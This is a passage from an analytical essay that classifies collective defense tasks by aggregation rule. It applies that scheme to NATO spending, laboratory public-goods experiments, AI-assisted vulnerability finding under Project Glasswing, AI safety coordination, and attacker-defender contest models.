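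The finding that uncertainty did no harm under summation is less secure. Each version of the experiment had only eight to ten groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), whose design Carlsson and colleagues largely copied, groups reached a known threshold 80% of the time and an uncertain one 7% of the time. Students in both experiments pledged similar amounts under uncertainty, but Barrett and Dannenberg's gave only about half of what they had pledged, while Carlsson and colleagues' students in Vienna mostly kept their word. Carlsson and colleagues say this may be because Barrett and Dannenberg's subjects had played five practice rounds and could have learned from them how unreliable other people's pledges were, but they can't be sure.

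An older summation experiment suggests that pledges work best when people can check them. Sell and Wilson (1990) had groups of six decide how many of their tokens to contribute in each round. Subjects who could announce their intentions but never saw what the others had contributed gave 34% of their tokens. Those who could see past contributions but make no announcements gave 46%, and those who could do both gave 59%. Oddly, subjects who could do neither gave 60%, which suggests that announcements no one can check are worse than no announcements. The registry of emergency plans that Mengesha proposes for AI companies would probably need some way to verify that the promised teams exist.

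### Who pays for NATO

Governments differ from students in many ways, and the best evidence about free-riding by governments comes from military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated deterrence as a public good that the members of an alliance produce together. If NATO's forces deter an attack on any member, they protect all of them, and each country's forces add to the total, so deterrence is a summation task.

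As with the shared wall, a large ally with the same costs as a small one but more at stake would then pay for everything. In Olson and Zeckhauser's version, a country's wealth also affects how much protection it wants, so the small ally usually pays something, though less than in proportion to its size.

Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against NATO's budgets for 1964 by ranking 14 members by national income and by the share of that income they spent on defense. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last on both, with 1.7%. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical orders. The biggest exception was Portugal, which was poor but spent 7.7% because it was fighting colonial wars in Africa. Without Portugal, the same figures give a correlation of about 0.73. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the pattern reflected national interests, not bad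 faith. One remedy they favored was sharing the cost of each additional unit of defense, which works like the matching grant in the example of the ten defenders.

If an alliance moved from summation to best-shot, free-riding should get worse, because a small ally's contribution would no longer add anything. The Strategic Defense Initiative, a program President Reagan announced in 1983 to develop a shield against Soviet ballistic missiles, might have caused such a shift. A shield that covered the whole alliance could have made its defense depend on the most capable member. A panel study published in 2013 tested for this shift in NATO members' spending from 1970 to 1990. It found that the summation model fit the alliance in the 1980s, with no break toward best-shot. The study attributed this to the initiative being a public good for Americans but not for NATO as a whole, where it was one of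 several products of the alliance, and to its leaving the core of deterrence unchanged.

That seems right for the period, but it is a weak test of best-shot behavior. The shield never went beyond research and testing, so European governments had no working defense to free-ride on, and disbanding divisions because of it would have been reckless. The result does show that a leading power can't change its allies' behavior just by announcing a technical project.

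More recent budgets fit Olson and Zeckhauser less well. According to the estimates that NATO published in August 2025, the United States would spend 3.2% of its output on defense that year, and Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Norway would all spend more. All five border Russia. Italy, Canada and Spain have larger economies than any of them and were at about 2%. This agrees with Varian's rule about benefit-cost ratios, under which a country's exposure can matter as much as its size. Size still counts, though:

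| | US share of members' income | US share of members' defense spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 | about 60% | about 70% |
| 2025 | about 53% | about 62% |

These shares overstate what the United States contributes to NATO, because much of its budget paid for forces in Asia in both years. Any estimate of free-riding depends on how much of that spending one thinks protects Europe.

Between 2014 and 2025, the European members and Canada raised their defense spending from about 1.4% of output to about 2.3%, while the American share fell from 3.7%. In a summation task, allies should do more when the main contributor does less. But the allies also had more to fear after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and these figures can't show how much each cause contributed. The allies also adopted a common target of 2% in 2014, when only three of them met it, and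 NATO expected all of them to meet it in 2025. A uniform target weakens the pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser found, because it sets the same share for Luxembourg as for the United States.

### Small stakes, students and practice

The students at Wisconsin earned an average of $12.85 for less than an hour, and they might have behaved differently for much larger sums. Andreoni and colleagues note that the ultimatum game produces similar results with sums from $1 to $100, though players who repeat it for high stakes become less likely to reject unequal offers. If that tendency continues at much higher stakes, governments facing ruin may accept unfair burdens that students refuse. But this extrapolates far beyond $100, and a government also has to explain the burden to its voters.

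How much it matters that the subjects are students seems to depend on the game. Roth and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, along with a market game in which nine buyers typically bid for one object. In the market game, players in all four countries reached the predicted result by the tenth round. In the ultimatum game, they stayed far from it, and results diverged between countries. The best-shot game is more like the market game, since it settled on the predicted outcome under both information conditions. Its result therefore seems more likely to hold for other people, though nobody has tested it on governments deciding about asteroids. I expect the summation results to generalize less well, because players there can act on their own ideas of fairness, and because Barrett and Dannenberg's results differed so much from those in Vienna.

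Repetition is a more serious limitation of these experiments. In most of them, the predicted behavior appeared only after several rounds, and a civilizational threat may come only once. In best-shot games, players learn over the rounds who will do the job, so a first attempt is more likely to end with two providers or none. In summation and weakest-link games, they learn to expect less of one another, so a first attempt may go better than the later rounds suggest. Isaac, McCue and Plott's groups captured half of the possible gain in the first round.

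The Vienna experiment most closely resembles a threat that comes once, because its students got no practice and no feedback. Without pledges, they reached even a known weakest-link threshold only 30% of the time. Governments can do far more than send one message. They can sign treaties, send inspectors, negotiate for years and rehearse. But Van Huyck's students could lose a round and still collect their money at the end of the hour, and no experimenter can impose a loss that rules out the next round for everybody. People facing such a loss might be more careful, or they might trust each other even less because a single betrayal would be final.

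## Tasks that mix the rules, and how to classify them

Outside the laboratory, contributions other than the lowest or highest usually count for something, though experimenters can design games in which they don't. Polio spreads from the least vaccinated district, but more slowly if the districts around it have vaccinated most of their children. Polio vaccination is therefore a weaker-link task, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. In a better-shot task, the largest contribution counts most, and a second defender still adds a little. The economist Richard Cornes extended the theory of public goods to such cases in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley later worked out the equilibria.

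### One formula for all the rules

Cornes and Hartley combine the contributions as

X = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The w's are weights, and ρ (rho) measures how well one party's contribution substitutes for another's. When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, X approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises toward plus infinity, X approaches the largest. Weaker-link tasks have a ρ below 1, and better-shot tasks have a ρ above 1.

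The table applies the formula to contributions of 3, 2 and 1, each with a weight of one third. At ρ = 1 this gives their average, which is one third of their sum. The third column compares the effect of a small increase by the lowest contributor with the effect of an equal increase by the highest.

| ρ | X | Value of an increase by the lowest contributor | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −∞ (weakest-link) | 1.00 | Only the lowest counts | A continuous range |
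| −3 | 1.37 | 81 times the highest's | One |
| −1 | 1.64 | 9 times the highest's | One |
| 1 (summation) | 2.00 | The same | One |
| 2 | 2.16 | A third of the highest's | Usually several |
| 4 | 2.39 | 1/27 of the highest's | Usually several |
| +∞ (best-shot) | 3.00 | Only the highest counts | One for each potentially active party |

When ρ is below 1, each extra unit from the same party adds less to X than the one before, so every party has a single best reply to what the others do. Cornes and Hartley prove that there is then exactly one equilibrium. For each possible X, they calculate the share of the total that each party would account for if it were content with that X. In an equilibrium, these shares must add up to 1. As X rises, every party's share moves in the same direction, so the shares can add up to 1 at only one value of X.

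The proof assumes that parties want more protection as they get richer, and also assumes a technical condition when ρ is negative. A, B and C don't meet the first condition, because wealth doesn't affect their choices. That is why identical defenders could divide the work on the shared wall in any way, although the total was fixed.

Low substitution also changes how parties respond to help. Under summation, a party does less when others do more. When ρ is negative, more effort by others makes a party's own effort more productive, and if ρ is low enough, the party responds by doing more. An outside donation to a weaker-link task may therefore increase local effort, whereas a donation to the shared wall would reduce it.

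### Softening the pure rules

In the pure weakest-link task, Hirshleifer and Varian expected the owners to settle on the best of the many equilibria. Cornes and Hartley test this by following the single equilibrium as ρ falls toward minus infinity. For identical parties, it ends inside the range of weakest-link equilibria, at a point normally worse for everybody than the best one.

The same thing happens to A, B and C. When their three stretches are nearly equal in height, a small increase by one defender raises X by only a fraction of what the same increase by all three would achieve, and the three fractions add up to 1. Each defender stops where its fraction of the benefit, e^(−X), equals its unit cost. Adding up the three conditions gives

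e^(−X) = 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.40,

or 60% protection, compared with 75% in the best equilibrium of the pure task. With ten copies of B, the costs add up to 1, and nobody builds at all. Cornes and Hartley's own example has the same pattern. If each party has an income of 12 and values defense and private spending equally, the best equilibrium has everybody contributing 6, but the limiting one has them contributing 4 when there are two parties and about 1.1 when there are ten. (When ρ is negative, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because X is then zero whatever one party does alone.)

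So the optimistic prediction for weakest-link tasks seems to depend on X being exactly the minimum. The prediction that large groups do worse matches what happened in laboratory experiments, where groups of 14 to 16 students fell to the lowest number. This is only a parallel, because those experiments used an exact minimum and the students probably chose the lowest number out of mistrust.

Above ρ = 1, each extra unit from a contributor adds more than the last, which favors concentrating the work. For the preferences Cornes and Hartley study, once ρ is high enough, any group that can sustain an equilibrium contains smaller groups that also can. Protection is higher with fewer contributors, so everyone except the last remaining contributor would like the others to drop out.

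This matters even for tasks that are not very close to best-shot. Suppose ρ is 2, all the weights are 1, and B already provides 2.30. If A adds 1, X rises only to 2.51. That is worth about 0.02 to A and costs 0.05, so A contributes nothing, although it would have contributed 0.69 under summation. In the only equilibria, either A or B contributes alone, as in the pure best-shot task.

### A procedure for classifying a task

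The formula assumes that every pair of parties can substitute for each other equally well, and it treats the task as one piece of work. Most defense tasks consist of several kinds of work, and it is usually easier to classify each kind separately:

1. Name the outcome, and say who shares it.
2. Split the work into steps that different parties could carry out.
3. For each step, suppose that one party does nothing, and ask whether effort by another can make up for it. If one competent effort is enough for everybody, the step is best-shot. If another party can make up the loss unit for unit, it is summation. If nothing done elsewhere helps, it is weakest-link, and if the step yields nothing until contributions reach a set level, it is a threshold task.
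4. Ask how the steps combine.

Classifying a task starts with identifying the outcome, because the same work can fall under different rules for different outcomes. Polio vaccination, for example, is a weakest-link task for a country that wants to be able to stop vaccinating, but not for one that only wants to protect its own children.

Even when a step is weakest-link, another party may be able to do the missing work, as A did when it built on C's land. Whether this is possible is worth asking separately, because some parties contribute by refraining from something, and no one can refrain on another party's behalf.

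Steps that must all succeed form a series, which can behave in two ways. If each step passes on a fixed share of what it receives, the result is the product of the shares, which corresponds to ρ = 0 in the formula. If each step can handle only a fixed amount, the result is the capacity of the slowest step, and improving any other step does not increase it.

### Finding flaws in software

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an intruder could use to break in or do damage. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not release the model to the public because no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than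 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain.

The shared outcome is that the software that societies depend on has no flaws that intruders can exploit. Someone has to find each flaw, someone has to check that it is real, the program's maintainers have to repair it, and everyone who runs the program has to install the repair.

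Finding a particular flaw is a best-shot step. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that many other programs use. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. Repeating the weaker tests did not make up for their weakness, and once the flaw had been found, nobody needed to find it again.

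Finding all the flaws in a program is closer to a search, in which different finders may notice different things. The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, gives some idea of how much extra finders add. Teams built AI systems that found and repaired flaws without human help, and for the final the organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. DARPA announced that the seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, found about four fifths of those alone, so the other six teams together added roughly a quarter to the best finder's total, which is a better-shot pattern. Extra finders would add more if they divided the code among themselves, as Glasswing's partners do when each scans its own software.

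Some evidence of overlap also comes from outside competitions. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and he expects such cases to multiply because Anthropic is holding so many unreported findings. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had also marked roughly 1,654 entries in its public ledger as duplicates. Those entries are of little use for judging the value of a second finder, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that its own models had found twice.

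In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complains that Anthropic won't release the details needed to judge its results. If he is right, the world already had several capable finders, and if not, it will probably have them soon, since Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

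### Checking, repairing and installing

Checking is a summation step, because any trained person can examine any report. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to do it. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, though the confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers may never fix. Most of the possible flaws were still waiting for review.

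Repairs are slower still. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May 22 figures to an open-source security mailing list, so they can be compared with November's.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
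| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws repaired doubled. Maintainers repaired 532 flaws in a little over five months, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if new reports stopped. The true time is probably shorter, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them are wrong, and it may not have noticed every repair. VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger in November. The ledger hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference from 629, but repair is far behind discovery on either count.

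The delay depends a lot on who controls the code. In three weeks in the spring, companies used another Anthropic product to repair more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own programs, according to Anthropic. By late November, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign someone to fix it the same day, while a volunteer maintainer has to read a stranger's report, decide whether it is right, and find time to make the fix.

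The procedure splits repair into two steps, writing and releasing. Writing a repair is a best-shot step, since one good repair serves every user and anybody can write it, including an AI system. Releasing it is up to the project's maintainers. Extra repairs in one project don't fix flaws in another, and a computer that runs both programs is exposed if either has an open flaw. Releasing repairs is therefore close to a weakest-link step across the programs that a computer runs.

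Installing is also hard to delegate. Anthropic warns that its count of repaired flaws does not guarantee that the repairs are in wide use. An unrepaired computer mainly endangers its owner and the people who rely on or connect to it, so careful owners gain a good deal from their own efforts. I would call installation a weaker-link task for most flaws, and nearly a weakest-link task for flaws that would let damage spread from one machine to many. Automatic updates come closest to shoring up, because the supplier does most of the work for every user.

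### What another finder is worth

Suppose defenders find 90% of the flaws in a set of programs, maintainers repair 12% of those, and users install half of the repairs. Together they close 5.4% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.12 × 0.5). Finding every flaw would raise that to 6%, while doubling the repair rate would raise it to 10.8%.

Even this may overstate the value of finding more flaws, because it assumes that maintainers repair a fixed share of the reports they receive. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were at capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly. If they can handle only so many reports a month, another finder adds nothing and may do harm by taking up their time. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanner were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. Among flaws that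 both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have trouble deciding what to fix first.

A defender who wants to help should therefore pay for checking and repair. In June Anthropic said it would shift its support toward this work, and it had already partnered with an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers deal with bug reports. Shoring up has its usual problem here, since thousands of companies may rely on one open-source program and each would prefer that another paid its maintainers. Anthropic has private reasons to pay, because its own systems run on much of this software and the project has brought it a lot of publicity.

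Deadlines are a cheaper remedy. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days so that maintainers can repair it and users can update, and then they publish the details. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline should help where maintainers are slow because nobody is pressing them. Where they are already working as fast as they can, the details of more flaws would be published before a repair is ready. The requests to slow down suggest that many volunteers are in that position, whereas large companies can probably speed up more easily.

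### Sorting the work of AI safety

Scholars have also applied these categories to AI safety, the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) distinguish situations that depend on a single actor from those that depend on some combination of actors, but they put more weight on whether private and common interests agree. Companies that want a common technical platform mostly want the same thing, whereas companies racing to build a powerful system may each gain by cutting corners. Checking whether interests agree is a useful addition to the procedure because the aggregation rule describes only how contributions combine, not whether anyone is tempted to withhold them.

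*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's Martin School and its partners, describes shared standards as an aggregate effort, unsafe development anywhere as a weakest-link problem, and research breakthroughs as best-shot.

Blomquist and colleagues compare AI standards to the control of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, where producing and consuming countries all had to take part. Adoption is a summation task if the outcome is the total harm from many ordinary failures, such as biased decisions or leaks of private data, because each developer that adopts the standard removes its own part of the harm. But Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Suppose ten countries each host a tenth of AI development, and nine adopt a standard. Without flight,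 the standard covers 90% of development. If a third of the developers in those nine countries move to the tenth, it covers 60%. One lax country can undo part of what the others have done, which moves the task toward weakest-link. Drafting the standard is a best-shot task, since one good draft is enough, but the draft has little effect until enough developers adopt it.

The weakest-link label fits best when a single system could do worldwide damage, because one developer's care can't make up for another's recklessness. Blomquist and colleagues recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. For the most extreme risks, the links are currently the few developers able to build the most advanced systems, but their number will grow as the technology gets cheaper.

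Even among those few, the careful developers matter. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and a fifth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 13.5%. If the four careful developers halve their risk, the combined chance falls to 11.8%. If the careless one halves its risk instead, the combined chance falls to 8.7%. So this is a weaker-link task, in which most of the benefit comes from improving the worst performer. Others can give that developer testing tools or monitoring systems, but, as with the sellers of synthetic DNA, they can't count on it to match their caution.

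The best-shot label covers advances such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that the world should concentrate resources on key technical problems and make sure that the solutions reach everyone. Concentrating resources makes sense once people know which method works. Until then, research is like the search for a cure, and funding several different ideas makes more sense.

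A breakthrough also protects people only if developers learn of it and use it. Advances in AI safety are harder to share than a vaccine because safety research overlaps with research that makes systems more capable. The Oxford paper calls this the "safety-capability paradox". A better understanding of a model's inner workings could help people both supervise it and build riskier applications. A government that makes such an advance may keep it from rivals, in which case it is no longer a public good.

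Blomquist and colleagues list work that is fairly easy to separate from capabilities, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. They list other work as tightly coupled, including reliability improvements and much of the research on getting advanced systems to do what people intend. Free-riding theory suggests that companies will neglect the separable work more, since reliability also makes a product easier to sell. The separable work is also safer to share, so it seems the better use of public money. Each developer then still has to adopt the results itself.

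The table classifies the steps of the defense tasks discussed so far. The last column shows whether another party can do the missing work.

| Task | Step | Rule | Can another party do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | Finding them | Summation, weighted by location | Mostly |
| | Deflecting one | Best-shot, with a threshold for the total push | Yes, with a capable space program |
| Smallpox and polio | Clearing the last cases | Weakest-link | Yes, with local access |
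| | Paying for a poor or reluctant country | Close to best-shot | Yes |
| New cures | Searching for one that works | Close to summation if the tries are independent | Yes |
| Synthetic DNA | Writing screening software | Best-shot | Yes |
| | Refusing dangerous orders | Weakest-link against a persistent buyer | No |
| Greenhouse gases | Cutting emissions | Summation | Yes |
| Tsunami warning | Building the sensor grid | Threshold | Yes |
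| Military alliance | Deterring an attack | Summation | Yes |
| Failed AI safeguards | Keeping emergency teams and funds | Summation | Yes |
| | Shutting down a model on a provider's machines | Weakest-link | Only with authority over the provider |
| Software flaws | Finding one flaw | Best-shot | Yes |
| | Finding all the flaws | Better-shot, or summation if finders divide the code | Yes |
| | Checking reports | Summation | Yes |
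| | Writing a repair | Best-shot | Yes |
| | Releasing repairs for every program | Close to weakest-link | Rarely |
| | Installing repairs | Weaker-link | Partly, through automatic updates |
| AI safety | Searching for a new method | Close to summation if the tries are independent | Yes |
| | Drafting a standard | Best-shot | Yes |
| | Adopting a method or standard | Summation for ordinary harms, weaker-link for catastrophic ones | No |
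| | Refraining from dangerous development | Weaker-link | No |

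## Defense against an adversary who chooses where to strike

Most of the threats discussed so far do not react to the defense. An asteroid is as likely to hit a neglected region as a protected one, but an attacker looks for the weak point. Suppose nine of ten sites would each stop 90% of strikes and the tenth would stop only 10%. If strikes land at random, the defense stops 82% of them, and the same improvement at any site raises that figure equally, so the defenders face a summation task. If an informed attacker picks the site, the defense stops 10% of strikes, and only an improvement at the worst site helps, so the defenders face a weakest-link task.

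### Spreading a limited budget

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how a defender should spend a limited budget against chance and against an adversary. The defender should concentrate the money where it does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary.

Suppose a strike or an accident would cause a loss of 100 at a port or 80 at a dam. The defender has ten units of effort, and each unit cuts the loss by 4 at the port or by 5 at the dam. If both sites are equally likely to suffer an accident, all ten units should go to the dam, which leaves a loss of 100 at the port and 30 at the dam, or 65 on average. But an attacker would then hit the port and cause a loss of 100. Putting about 7.8 units into the port and 2.2 into the dam leaves a loss of about 69 at either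 site. That plan is only slightly worse against accidents and much better against an attacker, so in this example a defender who doesn't know which threat it faces should spread its effort.

Governments often prepare for all kinds of emergencies at once. Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that this "all-hazards" approach doesn't explicitly consider how terrorists will respond to protective measures.

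### Varian's attacker

Varian adds a single attacker to his model of shared defense. The attacker's effort y offsets the defender's effort x, so the defense holds with probability P(x − y), and each side's effort has a maximum. The defender still has unit cost c and values success at v, while the attacker has unit cost d and values the defense's failure at w. According to Varian, the outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If c/v is lower than d/w, the attacker makes no effort, and the defender makes just enough to deter it. If d/w is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep the defender at that maximum.

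Suppose defender A has a ratio of 0.05 and the attacker has a ratio of 0.10. A builds to 3.00, as it would against a threat that doesn't react. A small attack then raises the chance of failure by only half as much as it would need to be worthwhile for the attacker.

A large attack might benefit the attacker. P rises by less with each added unit of defense, so each added unit of attack lowers P by more than the one before. An attack of 3.00 would cancel A's effort, costing the attacker 0.30 and gaining it 0.95. Varian's equations cover only small changes in effort, so they leave out this possibility. In the example, his conclusion holds only if the attacker can't muster more than about 1.25 units of attack.

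If the attacker's ratio is 0.02 instead and its maximum effort is 1, it uses that maximum. A then restores its 95% protection by building to 4.00, four times the attacker's effort. A uses its own maximum only if it runs short of capacity. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025), which models each side as dividing a fixed endowment between fighting and producing, likewise finds that a defender may spend more on the conflict than the attacker, even if it has no special aversion to losses.

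### Holding every front

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a defender who must hold several fronts against an attacker who needs to win only one. Each front works like a raffle in which effort buys tickets. If the defender puts x_D into a front and the attacker puts in x_A, the defender holds it with probability

x_D/(x_D + x_A),

or one half if neither makes any effort. Luck on one front is independent of luck on the others. The defender receives v_D if all n fronts hold, the attacker receives v_A if any of them falls, and a unit of effort costs each side 1.

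*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, which also tests the model in a laboratory, proves that its equilibrium is unique. If v_D is at least (n − 1)·v_A, the two sides make these efforts on every front:

x_D = v_A·v_Dⁿ⁺¹/(v_A + v_D)ⁿ⁺¹

x_A = v_A²·v_Dⁿ/(v_A + v_D)ⁿ⁺¹

The defender's effort exceeds the attacker's in the ratio v_D/v_A, so it holds each front with probability v_D/(v_A + v_D).

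If v_D is less than (n − 1)·v_A, the defender fights only some of the time. With probability v_D/((n − 1)·v_A) it puts v_D·(n − 1)ⁿ/nⁿ⁺¹ into each front, and otherwise it puts nothing into any of them. The attacker always puts v_D·(n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹/nⁿ⁺¹ into each front.

The table gives the results when the defender values success at 4 and the attacker at 1.

| Fronts | Chance that the defender fights | Chance that every front holds | Defender's payoff |
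| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 2.56 |
| 2 | 100% | 64% | 1.54 |
| 3 | 100% | 51% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 100% | 33% | 0 |
| 10 | 44% | 15% | 0 |
| 20 | 21% | 8% | 0 |

A defender that must hold ten fronts gains nothing by holding nine, so it has to fight for all of them or none. If it always fought, the attacker would attack so hard that the defense would take more effort than it was worth. But if it never fought, the attacker would need almost no effort to win, and defending would be worthwhile again. Clark and Konrad find that even an advantage on every front doesn't make up for having to defend many of them.

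In a struggle over the survival of a civilization, the defender probably has far more at stake than the attacker. A defender with 100 times the attacker's stake holds every front 91% of the time when there are ten, but only 37% of the time when there are a hundred. An attacker whose effort costs half as much behaves like one with twice the stake, so cheaper means of attack also reduce the defender's advantage.

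Free-riding makes the defender's position worse. Suppose three countries each value success at 4, and one of them defends five fronts for all three. If it counts only its own stake, all five fronts hold 33% of the time. If it counted the combined stake of 12, all five would hold 67% of the time, and it would always fight if there were 13 or fewer fronts.

### Why both sides randomize

In the raffle, a weaker force sometimes wins. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) instead assumes that the larger force always wins, with ties going to the defender. Under this rule, there is no equilibrium in which both sides use fixed plans. If the attacker knew the defender's force at each target, it would send slightly more to the least defended one or not attack at all. If the defender knew the attacker's plan, it would match the force at that target and leave the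 others undefended.

Mathematicians have studied such contests since 1921, when Émile Borel analyzed two players who divide equal forces among three battlefields. Economists call these contests Colonel Blotto games. Paarporn and Marden (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, that any adversary who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it.

Suppose again that the defender values success at 4 and the attacker at 1, and that the defender must hold all five targets. In equilibrium, the defender leaves every target undefended 20% of the time. Otherwise it draws a random number between 0 and 0.8 and puts that much force at every target. The attacker picks one target at random and attacks it with a random force between 0 and 0.8.

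With these odds, neither side can do better by choosing differently. Another 0.1 of force costs the attacker 0.1 and raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1 to it. Another 0.1 at each of the five targets costs the defender 0.5 and raises its chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, which is also worth 0.5. The defense holds 40% of the time, and the defender's expected payoff is zero.

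The attacker strikes only one target because the defender puts the same force at all of them. If the attacker sent a force of 0.6 to one target and 0.4 to another, the smaller attack could succeed only when the larger one also did. Kovenock and Roberson show that the attacker strikes at most one such target in every equilibrium. A long period without attacks on most targets is therefore no evidence that they need less protection.

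*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* reports an experiment with 96 Purdue University students in which defenders had to hold all four targets. When the larger force always won, attackers struck at most one target 89% of the time if their prize was small and 81% of the time if it was larger, close to the theory's prediction. Under the raffle rule, the theory predicts attacks on all four targets, but more than half of the time attackers still struck at most one. Excluding attackers who spent far too much, those who spread their effort earned more than those who concentrated it. Defenders followed the theory more closely. In the raffle with the larger prize, they protected all four targets 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 83%.

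Kovenock and Roberson's model puts no limit on what defenders can spend, but real defenders have budgets. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) covers a defender with budget X and an attacker with budget Y, where each side has to keep to its budget only on average. If r = nY/X, the defender holds all n fronts with probability 1 − r/2 when r is at most 1, and 1/(2r) when it is greater. With ten fronts and equal budgets, that probability is 5%. The defender needs ten times the attacker's budget to reach 50% and a hundred times to reach 95%.

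Randomizing works only while the defender can hide its forces or move them quickly. If the attacker can see them before it strikes, the defender does better to deter it. With three targets instead of five, a visible force of 1 at each would deter an attacker who values winning at 1. That takes a total force of 3 and leaves the defender a payoff of 1, the same as it gets by randomizing. The defender is therefore indifferent, but everyone else who depends on the defense should much prefer the visible force, because it never fails and the randomized defense fails 37.5% of the time. Deterrence works only if the defender knows how much the attacker wants to win.

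### Groups of attackers and defenders

*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between a group of defenders, who face a weakest-link task, and a group of attackers, who face a best-shot task. A raffle between the two groups decides the outcome. In every equilibrium, all the defenders are active and make the same effort, while only one attacker is active and the others free-ride.

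Suppose three defenders value success at 10, 6 and 4, and three attackers value it at 2, 1.5 and 1. The defenders can settle on any of a range of common efforts, as in an ordinary weakest-link task, and the one with the least at stake sets the upper limit. At that limit, the result depends on which attacker is active:

| Active attacker's stake | Its effort | Effort of each defender | Chance that the defense fails |
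| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 20% |

Both rows are equilibria. When the attacker with a stake of 1 makes the effort, the attacker with a stake of 2 gets 0.40 by free-riding and would get 0.38 by taking over. Chowdhury and Topolyan show that the strongest attacker can free-ride only if the active attacker values success at least a quarter as much as the strongest does. If the attackers' efforts added up, the strongest attacker would always make the effort, and the defense would fail 33% of the time.

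Free-riding among attackers is an unreliable source of safety. The model assumes that attackers know one another's stakes and don't care who carries out the attack. If ten attackers act without knowing of one another, each with a 5% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Some attackers also want the credit, so they gain less from leaving the attack to others.

If the defenders' efforts add up instead, only the defender with a stake of 10 contributes. Its effort is 1.39, about half the three defenders' combined effort in the table's first row. Against the attacker with a stake of 2, the chance of failure falls from 33% to 17%. The defenders would gain a lot from a common wall, even though it would bring back free-riding.

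### Changing what the defender has to hold

The simplest change is to have fewer places to guard. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or gave them up, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now officially hold it.

Kovenock and Roberson's formula makes it possible to compare this with adding backups. They call a group of targets a best-shot network if the attacker must win every one of them to do any harm. The defender's exposure is

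E = (number of targets without backups) + (sum of 1/m over the best-shot networks),

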